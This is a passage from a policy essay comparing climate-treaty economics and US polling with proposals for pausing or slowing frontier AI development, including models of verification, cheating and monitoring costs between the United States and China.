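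The survey asked only about compatriots, so it doesn't show that Americans underestimate the Chinese. Respondents also didn't have to keep the promises they made to interviewers. When the French government actually raised fuel taxes in 2018, the "yellow vest" protests forced it to abandon the next increase. Many protesters complained that the burden fell on ordinary drivers while the rich had received a tax cut. Voters may care more about fairness within their country than about fairness between countries.

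### What Americans say about slowing AI

Americans favoured caution on AI by large margins in two polls that did not ask them to consider a rival, such as China, carrying on. In a poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, conducted in the summer of 2025, two-thirds of respondents favoured a pause on systems that "can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place.

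Other pollsters have mentioned a downside of caution in their questions. Gallup and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentioned only slower progress. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that named China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Politico asked about falling behind. The poll closest to the choice Speaker Johnson described is Change Research's April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters, which Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

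| Poll | Price of caution, or aim of speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 80% for keeping safety rules, 9% for speed |
| Quinnipiac University | "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% for independent safety standards, 9% against |
| Fox News (Balara) | "to stay ahead of countries like China" | About 80% for a careful approach, 20% for speed |
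| Politico (Goddard) | "slow down and potentially fall behind" | Split |
| Change Research (Swartz) | "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China" | A majority for stricter rules |

Support for caution seems to shrink as the sacrifice becomes more explicit, although the polls also asked about different things. "Stricter rules" could mean a few tests before release, while "slow down" suggests more than that. The Politico result is the most striking, because 63% of its respondents also saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

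An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, asked people the same question about AI development before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted development to go as fast as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, but half still preferred limits.

Americans care whether the United States leads in AI, though surveys differ on how much. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that most consider it crucial, but a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 43% thought it extremely or very important (54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats). Ortutay and Sanders found that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Swartz concluded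 that voters want both U.S. leadership and safety rules, but that most choose safety when they have to pick.

These polls are better tests of the loss premise than of the fairness premise. A voter who rejects a slowdown because America might fall behind could be afraid of China, worried about jobs or offended at having to act alone. Pollsters could separate these motives by telling half of their respondents that China will adopt the same limits, and the other half that it won't but that the American lead is safe either way. The difference in support between the two groups would then indicate how much people object to making an effort that others don't share.

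A poll by the AI Policy Institute comes somewhat closer to testing whether Americans object to acting alone. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 71% of likely voters supported mandatory safety tests before release and 13% opposed them, while 55% supported international coordination and 26% opposed it. If Americans mainly objected to acting alone, coordination should have been more popular than testing. The comparison is imperfect, because the coordination question was about setting standards with allies, and voters who distrust international bodies may still want China to be bound. But it doesn't support the idea that Americans would accept safety rules only if other countries had them too.

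## Restraint on condition that others join

A government that refuses to hold back alone can still offer to do so if others join. The value of that offer depends on what agreement other governments will sign and keep, because no court can force a state to join a treaty or stay in one.

### Why voluntary agreements stay small or shallow

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied which treaties could survive if every country was free to leave. Suppose each of ten identical countries can make an emissions cut that costs it 5 units and brings 2 units of benefit to every country, including itself. If all ten cut, each receives 20 units of benefit, for a net gain of 15. A country that cuts alone receives only 2, for a net loss of 3, so no country will cut alone.

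Three countries can profitably cut together, because each pays 5 and receives 6. Their treaty holds because if one left, the other two would receive only 4 each and would stop cutting too. But a fourth country won't join, because it gets 6 for nothing outside the treaty and would net only 3 inside it, receiving 8 and paying 5. The treaty stops at three members, and the ten countries together gain 45 instead of 150.

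If the cut cost 19 instead of 5, all ten would join, because if one stayed out, the other nine would lose money by cutting and the treaty would collapse. But the total gain would then be only 10. In Barrett's model, treaties attract many members only when cooperation achieves little. Governments can also get more signatures by asking each country to do little more than it would have done anyway. The Paris Agreement, which lets countries choose their own targets and has nearly every country as a member, is closer to this shallow kind of treaty.

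Conditional offers have not worked well in climate talks either. Before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never adopted the 30% target. Its emissions fell by more than 30% anyway, partly because of the pandemic, so the condition seems to have had little effect on Europe or anyone else.

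The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did much better. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and nearly every country joined. Gan cites Barrett's later argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for each country to join and comply.

Conditional restraint is easier for AI in one respect, because a pause between the two leading powers needs only two members. Neither could leave openly and keep benefiting from the other's restraint for long. The greater danger is that one of them would stay in the treaty and cheat.

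### A climate club and a border tax

William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposed penalising countries that stay outside. Club members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a small uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, however cleanly the goods were made. In the ten-country example, staying out of an established treaty always saves a country 3 units, so a slightly larger penalty would bring every country in.

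Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 countries and regions. Without a tariff on outsiders, no club that made serious cuts was stable. A tariff of a few per cent was enough to attract most regions to a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but a price of $100 was much harder to sustain. The simulations assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs of their own, which looks optimistic. The club's tariff would also conflict with world trade rules unless governments changed them.

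The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is a milder measure. It charges only for the carbon emitted in making imported goods, and it covers only iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The European importer pays the charge, though it may recover some of it by paying the foreign manufacturer less. The importer reports the emissions from making the goods, or uses an official default figure, and subtracts the emissions for which a European factory would still receive free permits. For each remaining tonne, it buys a certificate at the price of a European permit, less any carbon price the manufacturer has already paid abroad.

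Suppose a foreign mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, a permit costs €75, and European mills get free permits for 1.4 tonnes. The importer then owes €45 per tonne of steel. The free permits for these industries shrink each year and end in 2034, after which the importer would owe €150. If the exporting country charged its mills €25 per tonne of carbon dioxide by then, the mill would pay €50 at home and the importer would owe €100. The total charge would still be €150, but a third of it would go to the exporting country's treasury instead of to Europe. The government that decides whether to price carbon would therefore gain revenue by doing so.

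Importers have owed the charge on goods brought in since January 2026, but they can't buy certificates until February 2027. It is therefore too early for trade figures to show much. Governments began responding before the charge took effect:

- China extended its national carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. Its commerce ministry still objected when the charge began, calling the default figures for Chinese goods unfair and discriminatory.
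- India has opposed the charge for years. The trade agreement it concluded with the EU in January 2026 left the charge in place but promised India any concession that the EU gave to others. It has also been setting emissions targets for heavy industry as the basis of a carbon market.
- Turkey, which sells about two-fifths of its exports to the EU, passed its first climate law in July 2025. The law provides for a carbon market, with a pilot phase planned from 2026.

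Turkey is the clearest case of European influence, because its exporters had the most to lose. China started planning carbon markets long before Europe adopted the border charge, so the charge may have affected only which industries China added and when. A new carbon market does little for exporters if nearly all its permits are free, since the EU deducts from the charge only what a manufacturer has paid. An exporter can also lower its charge without lowering emissions by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

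Poorer exporters object that the charge makes them pay for a problem that richer countries mostly caused. The United Nations trade body, UNCTAD, estimated in 2021 that a charge of $44 a tonne would cut leakage from 13% to 5% but lower developing countries' incomes by $5.9 billion a year. The EU does not exempt even the poorest countries, and small producers may struggle to measure their emissions well enough to avoid the default figures. An exemption would weaken the incentive to cut emissions and encourage companies to move dirty factories to the exempt countries. Returning the revenue to poor exporters' governments would address most of the complaint without those drawbacks, but the EU has promised only help with cleaner industry.

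### Proposals for AI

Amodei's three steps are to place outside evaluators in the companies, set common limits among democracies, and reach an agreement with China, though they need not come strictly in that order. Evaluators come first because they let others verify a company's promises about pace. He compares them to the supervisors bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would also require risk assessments, outside testing and the 60- to 90-day waiting period, which a government agency could lengthen.

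Amodei's plan assumes that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down before China agrees to anything, and that export controls can keep it there. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that America has other ways of restraining China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic made a similar assumption in its scenarios for 2028, writing that the democracies' main task is to avoid squandering their lead in computing power.

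Some critics think this plan does not go far enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50. After Anthropic adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of models separate today's AI from dangerous AI, the waits would total 84 days. The Toda Peace Institute objects instead to leaving the rest of the world until last, and wants a United Nations process to design checks that can work between rivals.

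The AI Futures Project would reverse Amodei's order, starting with an American pause and then negotiating. Lifland would have America resume only if the talks fail and Beijing seems determined to race regardless. Even then, America would go as slowly as it can without losing and try to slow China down as well. This approach would test the response premise through negotiation, whereas a government that refuses to negotiate because it believes China would never agree is assuming the premise.

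The group prefers an agreement called Plan A. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would sign in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and start again in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited centres. The plan depends on China opening its data centres to inspectors and on both governments keeping to the agreement for more than a decade.

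Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about what to limit. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match, while Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei's rule requires someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about that. Chips are easier to count, but companies can use the same chips for research or to answer customers' questions, so an inspector enforcing a cap has to find out how they are being used.

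A different proposal resembles Nordhaus's club. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. The threat works only if Washington will ease the pressure in return for a deal, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's wish to keep export controls in place whatever happens in the talks.

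| Proposal | Restraint towards China | Assumption about China |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's first two steps | Unilateral | It stays behind while America slows down |
| Waiting period or research cap in American law | Unilateral | It won't overtake during the delay |
| AI Futures Project's first choice | Unilateral pause, then mutual | It may agree, and inspectors can check |
| AI Futures Project's fallback | Only as much as the lead allows | It will race regardless |
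| Salib's bargain | Mutual, under threat | It will slow down to avoid throttling, but not to stay second |

China's foreign ministry first reacted to Amodei's appeal by calling it "fearmongering", which supports the more pessimistic assumptions. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think this probably reflected the rivalry with Washington, and that China's position may change if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. They also point out that American companies have not agreed on what a slower pace means. It could refer to what models can do, how much computing power goes into research, or how companies divide their resources between existing models and new ones. Chinese negotiators can hardly accept or reject an offer until Americans have settled that.

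### What an inspector sees

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the monitoring it requires. A country has to show its rival enough to prove that it is complying, but what the rival sees may also help it attack. If proving compliance means showing more than is safe, the two can't reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

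Counting AI chips reveals little about how a company trains its models, but it shows inspectors where the data centres are, which would help anyone planning sabotage. Checking what the chips are doing might require training records or code, which could contain the methods that a follower most wants to copy. The United States, as the leader, therefore has more secrets to lose. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

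Proving that something does not exist is harder still. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that a rival would have to believe both that the known AI systems lack the forbidden abilities and that no other systems are hidden. Ruling out hidden systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Even an honest inspection could soon be out of date, because anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

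### How long checks stay reliable

An agreement also has to leave time to respond after an inspector finds a violation. In Gan's model, a pause stops research but not the building of data centres. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more chips and takes less time to reach the frozen frontier, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

Gan works out how much monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and nobody finds out in time. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when:

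p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

That requires p to be at least 32%. The less time there is to catch a cheat, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32%. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Would both pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
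| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, while Plan A's pause is meant to last 60. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. A two-month delay in responding to a discovery would cut the 18.9 months to 10.9. If both countries also committed to the same safety research and could verify it, the agreement would last 25.5 months, because cooperation would be safer and therefore more valuable.

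Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so these dates don't predict how long a real treaty would last. The monitoring cost also leaves out the secrets an inspector might learn, a risk that would make agreement harder. The direction of the change is more robust. Catch-up time shrinks because computing power keeps growing, so a treaty that also limited new chips would keep its checks reliable for longer.

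A worse problem arises when Gan uses the takeoff scenario's high risks instead of the example's milder ones. Each country threatens to resume the race if the other cheats. But if racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, a country would rather keep waiting, and a rival that knows this has no reason to fear being caught. In this version, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less deadly, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.4.

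### Whether rivals can hold each other to a slower pace

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether two companies could keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them. Each can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits.

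The result depends on how that risk compares with the profit from moving faster. If the risk is relatively low, the companies race. If it is relatively high, racing regardless of the rival is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing down at least briefly even when its rival does not. In between, racing and a safe pace are both stable, as in a stag hunt. Companies at the safe pace stay there because each knows that if it breaks away, the other will race too.

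In one example from the middle range, a leader slows down for a while, sees its rival keep racing, and then races too. It ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. That supports a short trial of restraint. But the figure comes from one choice of numbers, and the loss would be larger if a few months' lead were decisive.

Hidden progress makes a safe pace harder to sustain. If companies see each other's models only when they go on sale, one of them can race in secret until then. Suppose safety research moves at half the fastest speed of development and models stay hidden for six months. A company that cheats can then gain a lead of three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. In the middle range, the safe pace survives only if companies can see each other's models soon enough, which is an argument for Amodei's evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh think their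 results might also apply to the United States and China, but the companies in their model care only about profit. A government that also counted the deaths in a disaster would have more reason to slow down, and one that valued power over its rival might have less.

In the equilibrium they describe, the leader can sustain the safe pace only by letting the follower catch up. That fits the claim that China won't accept second place, but it conflicts with Amodei's plan to keep the American lead and with Gan's finding that an agreement between near equals is harder to police. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and at the same monitoring cost the agreement could not begin. An American lead would therefore make an agreement easier to enforce but harder for China to sign.

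### Promising not to abuse a lead

China might accept second place more readily if it believed that the United States would not use its lead to destroy it. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could credibly promise this, mainly to reduce the danger that a frightened rival starts a preventive war. They identify two problems. A country with overwhelming AI would no longer fear the penalties that restrain it today, and a government with peaceful intentions now might change its mind, or lose an election, before it has that power.

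Many of the usual ways of proving good faith fail because a government planning to dominate its rivals would willingly make sacrifices to keep everyone calm until it was ready. Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose only if it broke its word. For example, it could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after an American attack. But no one knows how large the deposit should be, and a United States able to dominate its rivals might take the chips back by force.

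More modest steps include giving Congress a greater say over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave. Neither step would reassure a Chinese government that was certain America wanted to destroy it and would soon be able to. But Beijing is probably not certain of America's intent or its future ability, so partial reassurance could be enough to keep it from attacking. That reassurance might need to last only until China caught up. It is less clear that such steps would persuade China to stop trying to catch up.

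### Observing and answering a breach

| | Emissions | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can measure | Fuel use, and gases in the air | Chips, buildings and electricity, but not better algorithms |
| What inspections give away | Little of military value | Possibly training methods and the location of targets |
| Harm from a year of hidden cheating | Slightly more warming | Possibly a lead that others can't reverse |
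| Possible responses | Tariffs, public criticism, smaller cuts | Resuming development, cutting off chips, sabotage |

Cheating on environmental limits can go unnoticed for years without ruining an agreement. Emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, began to rise unexpectedly after 2012. Scientists reported the rise in 2018, based on air measurements, and traced much of it to eastern China a year later. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The extra emissions slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery but gave nobody a lasting advantage. In Gan's example, a secret AI programme that went undiscovered for five years would outlast the entire pause.

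Governments can also respond to a breach of climate limits without making the problem worse. If one country breaks its promise, the others can tax its steel and keep their own cuts. With AI, the most direct response is to resume the dangerous activity. Chip controls are an attractive alternative because they slow the country that cheated without speeding up anyone else. But they are mainly available to the United States and its allies, which control the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. China has no comparable way to punish an American breach, and with far less computing power it would struggle to catch up afterwards. It therefore has reason to ask for earlier warning of American cheating, or for limits on American chips, before it agrees to stop.
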